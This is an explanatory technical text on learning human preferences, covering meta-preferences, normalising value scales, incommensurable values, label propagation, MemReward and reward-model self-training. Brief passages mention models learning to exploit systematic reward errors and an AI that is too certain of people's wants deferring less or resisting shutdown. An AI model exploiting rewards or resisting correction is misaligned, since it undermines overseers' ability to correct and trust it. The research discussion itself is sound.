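A meta-preference changes the weights of ordinary preferences. The first meta-preference moves each bin weight one point towards its counterpart, which narrows the difference from 3 to 1. If its weight had been 1.5, it would have closed the difference. The second takes up to 2 points off every preference that doesn't involve a bin. Those preferences have weights of 2 and 1, so they fall to zero, which removes the belt term. Running the formula again gives about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs.

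This removes the odd values only because the robot happened to have a meta-preference that covered them. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 2, the same meta-preference would only have halved the odd blegg values. The meta-preference also removes the first function's penalty of 4.44 for each rube that left the room on the belt, which was sensible and was based on comparisons the robot had made.

Meta-preferences can also concern the procedure itself. In Armstrong's example, the robot might want to reduce each weight by its standard deviation, so that unsteady preferences count for less. The values then fall to 9 for rubes and 8.40 for bleggs. The final function moves closer to these values the more weight this meta-preference has relative to a default weight for the standard procedure. The robot's preferences don't determine that default, so somebody else has to choose it.

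In Armstrong's full proposal, a system sorts partial preferences by level, starts with the most abstract meta-preferences, and updates its procedure after each level. The researcher Charlie Steiner doubts that this would work with people. In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, he objects that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if a machine carried them out, and that an early mistake would affect every later stage. He writes that if he didn't trust an AI system, more steps of this kind would make him trust it less.

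He accepts that Armstrong's scheme needs meta-preferences, but attributes this to a flaw in its design. The scheme uses a series of separate modules that store nothing, with no lasting model of the person to keep the results consistent. He suspects that too much of it is designed by hand. In image recognition, researchers spent years on hand-designed systems before larger models and more computing power did better.

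The robot example supports part of his case. The robot has only a few short, clear meta-preferences, and one of them still removed a reasonable penalty. But a larger model would still require a decision about where the unlinked bleggs belong, and would make that decision harder to see.

### Adding scales with different units

Comparisons on one theme don't determine how much a point on that theme's scale is worth on another scale, just as comparisons within a group don't determine where that group ranks relative to others. The usual procedure is to *normalise* the scales by stretching or shrinking them to a common size, then multiply each by a weight and add them up.

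Suppose the woman with the train question has given enough answers to fit one scale for brevity and one for information about the strike, and the two themes have equal weight. One rule scores the best reply on each scale as 1 and the worst as 0. Another scores the best reply as 1 and the average reply as 0.

| Reply | Brevity | Strike information | Total, worst = 0 | Total, average = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
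| A: short, with warning | 7 | 5 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| B: short, no warning | 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| C: one line | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| D: five paragraphs | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.43 |
| E: five paragraphs, full account | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The first rule ranks E above B and the second ranks B above E. Both rules are reasonable and agree with her two original judgements, that A is better than B and that C is better than D.

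Each rule sets an exchange rate between information and brevity. B is 8 points ahead on brevity and E is 10 points ahead on information, so E wins if a point of information is worth more than 0.8 points of brevity. The first rule sets the rate at 1 and the second at 0.71, so E wins under the first and B under the second. "Equal weight" is therefore ambiguous unless we specify what the weights multiply.

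The result also depends on which replies are on the list. If we add a thirty-paragraph reply that scores −20 for brevity and 0 for information, the exchange rate under the second rule rises to 1.22 and E ranks above B, even though nobody would choose the added reply. Asking her to compare B with E would be better than using any rule, because her answer would show whether her own rate is above or below 0.8.

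Scales can also be combined in ways other than addition. Armstrong adds a second robot to the room and supposes that the first wants to achieve at least as much as the second. He defines the first robot's utility as either twice its own score or the sum of both scores, whichever is smaller. While the first robot is behind, only its own score affects its utility. Once it is ahead, a point for either robot adds the same amount, a change that a weighted sum with fixed weights could not produce.

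### Values that may not share a scale

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that sometimes the exchange rate doesn't exist, rather than merely being unknown. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equally good. They call this a *preferential gap*.

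A small improvement to one option shows how a gap differs from a tie. Suppose the secure country now comes with a slightly larger flat. If the two options had been equal, the larger flat would make the secure country the better choice. Many people would still be unable to choose, although they prefer the larger flat to the smaller one.

No scoring rule can represent this. The secure option with the larger flat must score higher than the one with the smaller flat. The democracy's score can't equal both, so the rule must rank the democracy above or below at least one of them, which is a preference the person doesn't have.

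An agent that has to choose can do so without a preference. A person deciding whether to emigrate might keep to the present arrangement or toss a coin, and an assistant that has to send one answer might ask a question instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system with a complete ranking would reliably push people towards one outcome, such as a career, before they had formed a view.

A more technical reply is that gaps in an agent's preferences let others exploit her. Suppose someone has the secure country with the larger flat. She doesn't prefer either that or the democracy, so she agrees to swap. For the same reason, she then swaps the democracy for the secure country with the smaller flat. After two trades she found acceptable, she has something worse than she started with. Philosophers call this a *money pump*, and some use it to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

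Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from recent work on decision theory that forbids accepting an option worse than one already turned down. She would then refuse the second trade. The rule works, but the agent has to remember what it turned down. They conclude that rationality doesn't require a complete ordering, only preferences that could be extended to one. Every partial order can be extended this way, by Szpilrajn's theorem, but the existence of an extension is no reason to adopt a particular one.

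Some designers want an agent's preferences to have gaps. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* describes agents that rank short courses of action against each other and long ones against each other, but have no preference between a short one and a long one. The paper defines a preference as a reliable choice and a lack of preference as a random one. Bradley–Terry scores can't describe such an agent. If it picks a long course half the time against each of two short ones, all three must get the same score, even if it always picks one short course over the other. Giving the two groups equal average scores would still create preferences between short and long courses, which the designers wanted to avoid.

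Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest that an assistant that works on many tasks should rank outcomes only within a given schedule of tasks. If it added up its scores across tasks instead, it would have a reason to steer the user towards easy ones. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

A gap in a person's preferences is different from a gap in a machine's information about them, which asking the person may help fill. A machine that fills either gap with a confident score may become harder to correct. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a robot has less incentive to defer to a person if it is too certain what that person wants and knows that they are irrational.

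### Methods that leave pairs unordered

A method can avoid false precision by keeping every exchange rate that fits the person's answers and ranking two cases only when all those rates give the same order. In the train example, the woman's preference for A over B requires a point of strike information to be worth more than 0.2 points of brevity. Her preference for C over D does not narrow the range further. Every rate above 0.2 puts B above D, so the method does too. It leaves B and E unordered because rates between 0.2 and 0.8 put B first and higher rates put E first.

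This also shows which question to ask next. A commenter on Steiner's post proposed having a system find every reasonable generalisation of people's answers, construct cases where those generalisations give different answers, and ask people about those cases. Steiner replied that people can't reliably state what they value, and that they do worse on complicated or remote choices. The commenter seems right about train replies, but forcing people to choose between political freedom and security may only hide the gap.

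Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list other options. An interval-valued utility gives each case a range and leaves two cases unordered when their ranges overlap. A conditional preference network records statements such as "if there is a strike, I prefer a warning, other things being equal", but not how many paragraphs the warning is worth. They warn against storing a long list of comparisons, which would take up a lot of space and give little guidance in new situations. A single score is compact, and they accept it for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another.

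*Partial label ranking* is a more established method. It learns from examples to predict how each new person would rank a fixed set of items, such as film genres. The predicted ranking is a *bucket order*, a sequence of groups of tied items. A model first estimates the probability that each item ranks above each other item, and a second step uses these probabilities to sort the items into buckets.

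Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025), in *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods*, compared ways of doing the second step. Their version of the Borda count adds up each item's probabilities of winning and ties two items whose totals differ by no more than a threshold. Ties can link into a chain, so with a threshold of 0.9, items with totals of 2.0, 1.3 and 0.6 are all tied, although the first and last differ by 1.4. Their version of Copeland's method, another voting rule, counts pairwise wins and treats close contests as draws.

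They tested these methods on 17 datasets, with none, 30 per cent or 60 per cent of the labels missing. With no labels missing, the standard method, bucket pivot, had the best average rank, 1.53 compared with 2.03 for Borda. With 60 per cent missing, Borda averaged 1.35 and bucket pivot 2.88, and Borda did better on 14 of the 17 datasets. That suggests simple scoring works well when judgements are missing, but the difference was not statistically significant in their test. They had also used 15 of the same datasets to choose the thresholds.

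A bucket order treats "equally good" and "can't be compared" alike, so it doesn't solve the problem of incommensurable values. If the democracy shares a bucket with the secure country, and also with the secure country plus a larger flat, then the two secure-country options share a bucket too, even though the person's one clear preference is for the larger flat.

Allowing ties also makes accuracy harder to judge. On a dataset of film preferences with 15 items, Copeland's method got the highest score with a threshold of 0.5, which put all the items in one bucket and so ranked none above another. It scored 0.443, where 1 is perfect agreement, and bucket pivot scored 0.439 with nothing missing.

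## Spreading labels across a similarity graph

Least squares scores only the cases that appear in somebody's comparisons, and developers usually have many more cases than that. Suppose they have ten thousand possible replies to the train question and the woman has judged four of them. The other 9,996 form an *unlabelled pool*, a set of cases that nobody has judged. *Label propagation* uses resemblances among the replies to extend her four judgements to the rest.

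### Averaging over neighbours

A *similarity graph* has a node for every case and an edge between cases that resemble each other. Each edge has a weight, and a larger weight means a closer resemblance. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux (2006), in *Label Propagation and Quadratic Criterion*, give two common ways to set the weights. One links each case to its k nearest neighbours with a weight of 1. The other uses this formula:

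w(i, j) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that describes case i, and σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Identical cases get a weight of 1, cases σ apart get 0.61, and cases 3σ apart get 0.01.

Xiaojin Zhu and Zoubin Ghahramani published the classic algorithm in 2002. It starts by giving each labelled case its label, say 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one, and every other case a provisional 0. It then replaces each score with the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, resets the labelled cases to their labels, and repeats until the scores stop changing.

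In a chain of four replies of increasing length, each is similar only to its neighbours. The woman marks the shortest 1 and the longest 0. If all three edges have a weight of 1, the first round gives the two middle replies 0.5 and 0, the second gives 0.5 and 0.25, and the third gives 0.625 and 0.25. The scores settle at 2/3 and 1/3, where each is the average of its two neighbours' scores.

Now suppose the pool has no replies of medium length, so the second reply is much less similar to the third. If the weight of the edge between them drops to 0.1, the scores change a lot.

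| Reply | Her label | Score with equal edges | Score with a weak middle edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second shortest | none | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Second longest | none | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Five paragraphs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, describe the result as a *harmonic* function, one in which every unlabelled score equals the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. A single matrix calculation gives the same scores as the repeated averaging:

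s(U) = (D(UU) − W(UU))⁻¹ W(UL) y(L)

U stands for the unlabelled cases and L for the labelled ones. y(L) lists the labels, W(UL) holds the weights of the edges between unlabelled and labelled cases, and W(UU) holds the weights among the unlabelled cases. D(UU) is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are each unlabelled case's total edge weight. For the chain with equal edges, the matrix in brackets has 2s on its diagonal and −1s elsewhere, and W(UL) y(L) is (1, 0). The answer is (2/3, 1/3).

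These scores also minimise an energy, with the labelled scores held fixed:

Σ w(i, j) (s(i) − s(j))²

The sum covers every edge, so a large difference between similar cases adds a lot to it. With equal edge weights, the sum is smallest when the values fall from 1 to 0 in three equal steps, which gives a total of 1/3. A single drop across the middle edge would give 1. If the middle edge instead has a weight of 0.1, the single drop gives only 0.1, while the equal steps give 0.23. The smallest possible sum is then 0.083, with five sixths of the drop on the middle edge.

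An unlabelled case's score is also the probability that a random walk starting there ends at a case labelled 1. The walk moves from neighbour to neighbour, following heavier edges more often, and stops at the first labelled case it reaches. For the second reply in the equal chain, this probability is 2/3.

### The assumption about boundaries

Label propagation assumes that labels change where cases are sparse. Inside a dense cluster, many strong edges keep the scores similar, so a large change is penalised least in the gap between clusters. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with points along two spirals, only a few of them labelled. The scores follow each spiral for its full length, which they could not do if each point copied the label nearest to it in a straight line.

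Preferences don't always change at gaps. Replies A and B to the train question differ by one sentence, so embeddings of the full texts would probably be very close. If the woman marks A as good and says nothing about B, a strong edge gives B nearly the same score, even though B lacks the warning she cares about. If the pool contains replies of every length, there is no gap in length, so the graph's scores change gradually with length even if she has a firm limit of two paragraphs.

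More judgements correct the scores near the new labels, but not the graph. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the matrix that spreads the labels doesn't depend on the labels' values. In the example of the man with eight routes home, whoever set the edge weights would still have made the choice between darkness and risk.

Zhu and colleagues tried to learn the weights by giving each feature its own distance scale and choosing the scales that brought the unlabelled scores closest to 0 or 1. This can suppress irrelevant features, but it favours confident scores whether or not they are correct. It also has a trivial solution, because as the distance scales shrink towards zero, every case takes the label of its nearest neighbour and all the scores approach 0 or 1. To avoid this, they had to add a small chance of jumping to any case on the graph.

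Fixing the labels exactly is risky if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe a version that adds the squared error on the labels to the energy, with a number μ that sets how much smoothness counts. With μ = 1 and equal edges, the replies in the chain score 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so even the labelled replies' scores move towards those of their neighbours. The score moves further when a label disagrees with everything around it, which helps if the label was a mistake but does harm if it recorded a real exception.

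If a part of the graph has no labels, its scores are undetermined, as with the documentaries that nobody compared with the films. Bengio and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores, which sets the scores in such a part to zero. Zero is halfway between good and bad when the labels are 1 and −1, but when they are 1 and 0 it means that every case in that part is rated bad.

### What goes wrong with very few labels

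Label propagation is less suited to scarce labels than the chain makes it look. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009) proved that if the cases vary in two or more dimensions and the number of labels stays fixed, the scores become nearly constant as the unlabelled pool grows without limit, except for sharp spikes at the labelled cases.

To see why, suppose the score climbs from 0 at one labelled case to 1 within a distance r, and stays at 1 everywhere else. The slope is 1/r, so the squared slope is 1/r². In d dimensions, the region where the score changes has a volume proportional to r^d. The cost of the spike is therefore roughly proportional to

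r^(d − 2)

In one dimension, the energy of a spike grows as the spike narrows, so a gradual slope has less energy. In three dimensions, halving the width halves the energy, and in twenty dimensions it divides the energy by about 260,000. In two dimensions the spike has to be shaped more carefully, but its energy also goes to zero. So in two or more dimensions, a function that matches every label and is flat elsewhere has almost no energy, and minimising the energy selects it. The relevant dimension is the number of ways in which the cases really vary, which can be much smaller than the length of the embedding. For replies to open questions it is surely more than two.

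In a larger pool, the random walk takes longer to reach a labelled case. By then it has wandered over the whole graph, so where it stops barely depends on where it started.

Nadler and colleagues demonstrated this with 3,000 points from two round clusters in a plane and two labelled points in each cluster. The labels were 1 and −1, and nearly every other score came out close to zero. Classifying the points by the sign of their score gave an error of 45 per cent, barely better than guessing. Using repeated averaging instead, and stopping after 1,000 rounds, before the scores had settled, reduced the error to 17.1 per cent.

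The order of the scores can be informative even when their values are useless. In a second experiment, in 20 dimensions, the scores became more alike as the pool grew, but the error with the best possible cut-off fell slightly. Zhu and colleagues had seen something similar with images of handwritten 1s and 2s. Most scores were close to 1, so a cut-off of one half classified most images as the digit 1. The ranking was still informative, and rescaling the scores to match the expected share of each digit gave much better results.

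Flat scores may therefore be less of a problem than they appear when a preference function only has to rank cases. They are a bigger problem for a reward model, because the Bradley–Terry formula turns tiny score differences into probabilities near one half.

The obvious remedy is more labels. *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe, 2020) examines how many are enough when the graph links points closer than a distance ε. Spikes form if the labelled fraction is far below ε², and the method works if the fraction is far above it. If ε is a tenth of the width of the data, the threshold is around one label per hundred cases, though the result doesn't fix the constant. For ten thousand replies, the woman would have to make about a hundred judgements instead of four.

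### Repairs

A spike has high energy again if the energy raises differences to a large enough power p instead of squaring them. Its energy is then proportional to r^(d − p), which grows as the spike narrows if p is greater than d. Livne (2026) tested this in *A Near-Linear-Time Solver for Graph p-Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning* on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with one labelled image per digit. Accuracy was 36 per cent with p = 2 and 64 per cent with p = 3. With five labels per digit, the two accuracies did not differ significantly.

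That is a large improvement from changing one exponent, but the theory probably doesn't explain it, because handwritten digits almost certainly vary in more than three ways and p = 3 should not satisfy the condition. Higher powers are also slower to compute. Livne mainly addresses this problem, and his solver handled a social network with 68 million edges in minutes.

In *Poisson Learning*, Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) found a simpler cause for much of the damage. On MNIST with one label per digit, their version of ordinary label propagation had an accuracy of 16 per cent, compared with Livne's 36 per cent, which shows how much the details of the set-up matter. The nearly constant score was an average of the labels, weighted towards labelled images with heavier edges, so one digit could win almost everywhere just because its single labelled image was well connected. When they subtracted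 this constant before choosing a digit, accuracy rose to 85.9 per cent, which showed that the spikes contained useful information.

Their own method, *Poisson learning*, builds the correction in. It doesn't fix the scores of the labelled cases. Each label instead acts as a source that feeds a fixed amount into the graph:

Σⱼ w(i, j) (s(i) − s(j)) = y(i) − ȳ at labelled cases, and 0 at all others

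Here ȳ is the average label. Subtracting it cancels the part of the spread that would be the same everywhere, so the scores reflect where each label's influence spreads before it mixes through the whole graph.

Other repairs change the set of functions the method can choose from. Nadler and colleagues discuss building the scores from the graph's few smoothest patterns, its leading eigenvectors, and fitting only their weights to the labels. This stays well behaved however large the pool becomes, but it works best when the classes form separate clusters. On points spread evenly through a box, it learned a boundary parallel to one side much more easily than slanted boundaries that look just as simple. *Graph-based Semi-Supervised Learning via Maximum Discrimination* (2026) chooses scores that maximise a measure based on AUC, and reports accuracy that is competitive with earlier graph methods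 and often better. AUC measures ranking, so it is a natural target for preferences, although the paper deals with classification.

### Spreading comparisons

Everything so far needs a label for each judged case, such as "good" or "bad", but most preference data consist of comparisons. One way to use them is to add the least-squares error on the comparisons to the energy:

Σ (y(i, j) − (s(i) − s(j)))² + μ Σ w(i, j) (s(i) − s(j))²

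The first sum covers the pairs somebody compared, and the second covers the edges. An edge has the same effect as a comparison in which the person called the two cases equal. If the woman puts the one-line reply 1 point above the five-paragraph reply, with equal edge weights and μ = 1, the four replies score 3/8, 1/8, −1/8 and −3/8. The two replies she never judged are now ranked too. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.75 rather than 1 because the edges pull the scores together.

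Edges can also supply missing links. A single edge between film A and documentary D would place D exactly level with A, and E one star below. Unlike the convention of equal averages, this placement is based on something about the films. But it is no better than that convention if A and D are similar only because both are about sailing.

Poisson learning could also spread the preference, although Calder and colleagues use it only for class labels. The preferred case becomes a source of 1 and the rejected case a sink of −1. On the equal chain, this gives scores of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. If the middle edge's weight drops to 0.1, the scores become 6, 5, −5 and −6. The gap widens because the two cases are now farther apart in the graph, although the woman's preference is no stronger.

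Adding up sources and sinks also brings back the defect that led Armstrong to his energy formula. If the five outcomes in his example are equally similar to each other, each one's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, so P and Q tie again.

A third option makes each pair a node, with a label recording whether the first case was preferred. Edges link pairs that differ in similar ways, so a judgement about one strike warning can spread to other pairs that differ by a warning. This avoids the problem with replies A and B, because the node now mostly describes the warning. However, the resulting preferences are not guaranteed to be transitive.

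### New cases and MemReward

Label propagation is *transductive*, meaning that it scores only a fixed pool of cases, but a preference function has to score cases that arrive later. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (2026) proves that error can fall faster with each added label when a method uses the pool, but the result covers only cases in that pool. To score a new case, Bengio and colleagues keep all the existing scores fixed and take the weighted average of its neighbours' scores.

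*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph to supply missing rewards while a language model trains by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model makes several attempts at each question and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. In most of the experiments, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *MemReward* assumes that only 20 per cent of the training questions come with rewards.

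The model first attempts the labelled questions. Each attempt consists of written reasoning, called thinking, and a final answer. The graph has separate nodes for questions, thinking and answers. Each question connects to the seven questions with the most similar embeddings and to the thinking in its attempts, and each piece of thinking connects to its answer.

A *graph neural network* then learns to predict the rewards. Every node starts with an embedding and goes through two rounds of message passing, in which it combines its neighbours' embeddings using weights learned from the labelled attempts. The classic algorithm instead averages neighbours' scores using weights fixed in advance. The network can learn to discount a neighbour that looks similar but is misleading, which matters because neighbouring questions shared the same reward only about 80 per cent of the time.

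When the model attempts an unlabelled question during training, the method links it to its seven nearest labelled questions and runs the network. A predicted probability above 0.5 becomes a reward of 1, and anything else becomes 0. The labelled questions keep their true rewards. On a separate test set, the network predicted 83.8 per cent of rewards correctly, compared with 77.5 per cent for a vote among the nearest questions.

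Luo and colleagues tested the trained models on ten sets of problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. These are the average scores over six runs for a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Rewards used in training | Score | Share of the full-label score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% true rewards only | 75.67 | 95.6% | 0% |
| 20% true, the rest by fixed propagation | 75.97 | 96.0% | 9% |
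| 20% true, the rest by MemReward | 77.02 | 97.3% | 39% |
| 100% true rewards | 79.12 | 100% | 100% |

On a model with 3 billion parameters, MemReward reaches 97.3 per cent of the performance with full labels, compared with 95.6 per cent when training uses only the labelled questions. Full labels add 3.45 points over the labelled questions alone, and MemReward recovers 1.35 of those points, or 39 per cent. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it recovers 5.38 of 7.75 points, or 69 per cent. The gains over labelled data alone are statistically significant on both models. On the 3-billion model, they also held on three datasets from which the network had no training examples.

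Fixed propagation recovered only 0.30 points, possibly because the training method rewards each attempt relative to the others at the same question. If rewards spread only through similarity between questions, every attempt at a question gets the same score and the model learns nothing from them. MemReward can score attempts differently because it also uses their thinking and answers. In one example, a word problem about pints of juice, the neighbouring questions each had between zero and five correct attempts out of eight. The network scored the five correct attempts at the juice problem between 0.58 and 0.77, and the three wrong ones below 0.05. *Self-training*, in which the model's own confident answers supply the missing rewards, scored 72.55, worse than using no extra rewards.

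The 20 per cent figure needs a qualification, because each of the larger datasets had 300 labelled questions for choosing the best version of the model, in addition to the 150 for training. All the methods had access to these labels, so the comparison is fair. But a developer with only 150 labels would have to set some aside for choosing the model.

A more serious doubt comes from a test that Luo and colleagues ran to show that the method tolerates errors. They randomly flipped predicted rewards while training the smaller model. With a 50 per cent chance of a flip, the rewards contain no information, yet the model still scored 67.09, compared with 68.10 using the real predictions and 62.72 using labelled questions alone. So 4.37 of the 5.38 points gained remained when the graph supplied no information.

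Luo and colleagues credit the true rewards that stay in the mix and the comparison of eight attempts per question. That may explain why noise did little harm, but not why labels assigned by coin toss did so much better than leaving the unlabelled questions out. On this model, accurate propagation seems to account for about one point. They didn't repeat the test on the larger model, so we don't know whether the 1.35 points there have the same source.

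### MemReward on human preferences

A correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't depend on who is asking, so these results show little about preferences. Luo and colleagues ran one experiment on human choices, using 1,500 conversations from Chatbot Arena (an earlier name for LMArena), with ties removed. They turned each comparison into the question "Which response is better, A or B?" and rewarded the model for picking the reply the person had picked. Of the 750 training questions, 150 had rewards.

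The 3-billion model agreed with people on 57.33 per cent of the test questions after training on the labelled questions alone, 59.00 per cent with MemReward and 63.00 per cent with all the labels. MemReward therefore closed 29 per cent of the gap. With 450 test questions, each score is uncertain by about four and a half points either way, so the gain of 1.67 points could easily be due to chance. Luo and colleagues report no significance test for this experiment.

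Even with every label, the model was only 13 points better than guessing, so there was little signal to spread. The experiment also only predicted choices. It didn't use the resulting judge to train a chatbot, where systematic mistakes in the predicted rewards could do more damage than random ones. Luo and colleagues leave systematic mistakes, and models that learn to exploit them, to future work.

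## Training a model on the labels and letting it label the rest

Someone has to decide which similarities matter before labels can spread across a similarity graph. *Self-training* leaves that decision to a model. A developer fits a reward model to the judgements people have made, uses it to predict the ones they haven't, and then trains on those predictions as if they came from people. A prediction used as training data in this way is called a *pseudo-label*.

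### The self-training loop

In each round, the developer fits the model to the human labels and runs it on every pair in the unlabelled pool. The developer keeps only the pseudo-labels that the model gives with a high enough probability, then fits the model again on these and the human labels together. The cut-off is the *confidence threshold*, τ. The refitting step makes this sum small:

L(human labels) + λ L(pseudo-labels with a probability above τ)

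L is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the reply marked as better. λ sets the weight of the pseudo-labels. Without a threshold, the loop would achieve little because the pseudo-labels would only repeat the model's existing predictions.

Suppose a reward model for the train replies gives 0.3 for each point of brevity and 0.2 for each point of strike information, on the scales used earlier. Its scores match both of the woman's judgements. If it labels only pairs where one reply has a predicted probability of winning above 0.8, it labels three of the eight pairs she never judged. All three include reply D, which is long and uninformative. The pair of B and E stays unlabelled because the model gives B a probability of only 0.60.

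The three easy pairs can't show how many paragraphs a warning is worth, because D loses whatever the number is. Refitting on them still changes the model, because each pseudo-label counts as certain. This pushes the probabilities towards 1, mostly by increasing both weights. If a few rounds quadruple the weights, the probability that she prefers B to E rises to 0.83 and passes the threshold. The model then labels B as preferred, although nobody asked her about that pair. If the two starting weights had been swapped, which also fits her judgements, the model would have labelled E as preferred.

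### Results for robots and reward models

In *SURF*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2022) used the loop to train simulated robots from comparisons between short clips of their movements. Their threshold was 0.99 for most tasks and 0.999 for the rest. A threshold of 0.95, common in image recognition, did worse, perhaps because a comparison has only two possible answers. On a task called Window Open, a robot trained with 400 comparisons did as well as one trained on the true reward, while the method they built on had needed 2,500. Some of the improvement came from a second technique, which crops the clips at random and assumes the preference stays the same.

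The teacher in these experiments was a program that had access to the true reward and never made a mistake, so the experiments don't show how human error would affect the loop. *LEASE* (2024), a later method for the same kind of problem, keeps a pseudo-label only if it has both high confidence and low uncertainty.

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to language models in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, calling the method SSRM. Their model takes two replies together and gives the probability that each is better. Unlike a Bradley–Terry model, it doesn't give each reply its own score, so its preferences can be circular. They used a threshold of 0.8 and ran three rounds, restarting from the same initial model each time to avoid overfitting. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of better and worse replies.

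| Model | Human labels used | Before self-training | After three rounds | With all the human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM | none | 58.0% | 70.1% | not tested |

Self-training closed 76 per cent of the gap for Gemma and 88 per cent for Llama. PairRM needed no new labels to start because it was already a reward model. The labelled sets described as "small" were still large. Llama trained on 175,000 human labels alone scored 83.7 per cent, so self-training helped this model about as much as quadrupling the labels. He and colleagues chose the smaller set because the larger one left little room for improvement.

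PairRM's accuracy also fell on a set of difficult chat questions, where the test tends to favour the simpler reply, though this is not visible in the averages. It dropped from 53.3 to 43.0 per cent, which is worse than guessing. PairRM had received no new human labels, so training on its own pseudo-labels caused the drop.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) used far fewer labels in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*. Their method gives pseudo-labels to single replies instead of pairs. It estimates how the scores of winning and losing replies are distributed and sets the cut-off where the estimated number of mistakes is lowest. Training starts on the human labels and gradually shifts towards the pseudo-labels. Mistral 7B, trained this way with 611 labelled pairs, reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7 per cent. SSRM reached 14.9 per cent with the same labels, and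 the best competitor with ten times as many reached 19.1 per cent. On Llama 3 8B with 611 pairs, the new method and SSRM were about level.

I doubt that all of the gain on Mistral came from extending people's preferences. The pool consisted of answers that developers already use as examples for chatbots to imitate, so learning from it would probably help whatever the 611 labels contained. A toy experiment in the same paper supports this doubt. Lee and colleagues swapped half the labels in a set of ten pairs, so the labels no longer showed which side people preferred. Their method still scored 75.7 per cent, but it scored only 56.3 per cent with 100 such pairs.

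More recent methods mostly add filters. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a reward model that writes out its reasons, and discards uncertain labels and poor reasons. *ConsistRM* (2026) withholds a label when the model's current prediction conflicts with its earlier ones. *PerSPL* (2026) runs the loop with separate pseudo-labels for each user and restarts the reward model from random values every round.

### How early errors reinforce themselves

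*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong pseudo-label reinforces itself when a model trains on its own majority answers. The model attempts a question many times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If that answer is wrong, training rewards the attempts that gave it and not the correct ones. The wrong answer then becomes more common, wins the next vote by a larger margin, and looks more reliable.

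More votes don't help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of error. A small sample of attempts may produce a majority that differs from the model's usual answer, or the usual answer may itself be wrong. For a question with two possible answers, the chance of a wrong label is

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

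B is 1 if the model's usual answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and V is the chance that the majority vote among sampled attempts differs from the usual answer. Extra attempts reduce V but do not change B. If the model is right in 60 per cent of its attempts at a question, a vote among 25 attempts is right about 85 per cent of the time. If it is right in 40 per cent, a vote among 25 attempts is right about 15 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 about 2 per cent.

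A confidence threshold doesn't filter out mistakes the model is confident about. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that this kind of training can improve a model at first and then make it collapse. It lists several safeguards that reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

Human corrections can break the cycle if they fix the most harmful mistakes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compared ways of choosing which wrong pseudo-labels to correct. Correcting those that most changed what the model would learn worked best, and training still collapsed with the other methods, including random choice. However, the experiment used the true answers to find the most harmful mistakes, and a developer who had those answers wouldn't need pseudo-labels.

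Most of this evidence comes from problems with correct answers, such as mathematics, where someone can check the result. Only the person can confirm whether a predicted preference is right. If an early reward model favours long replies a little too much, it labels too many of the long replies in the pool as preferred, and the next model learns to favour them more. The predictions then become more consistent while moving further from what the person wants.

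### A probe trained on 500 pairs

One way to avoid the cycle is to label the pool only once. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) did this in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* with a *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on a larger model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. They call the method label propagation, although it uses no graph. The idea is that a language model may already represent what people like about a reply, even if it can't express this in its judgements.

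They took 500 pairs that people or models had already labelled. They ran each reply through the language model together with its prompt, and recorded the activations at the last token, the final piece of text, in three layers just past the middle. The probe learned to give preferred replies a value near 1 and rejected ones a value near 0:

f(h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula with w · h + b in place of the score gap. For each pair in a pool of up to 50,000, the reply with the higher value became the pseudo-winner, with no confidence threshold. The probe is a full preference function because w · h + b gives every reply a score. It takes less than a minute to train once the activations are available.

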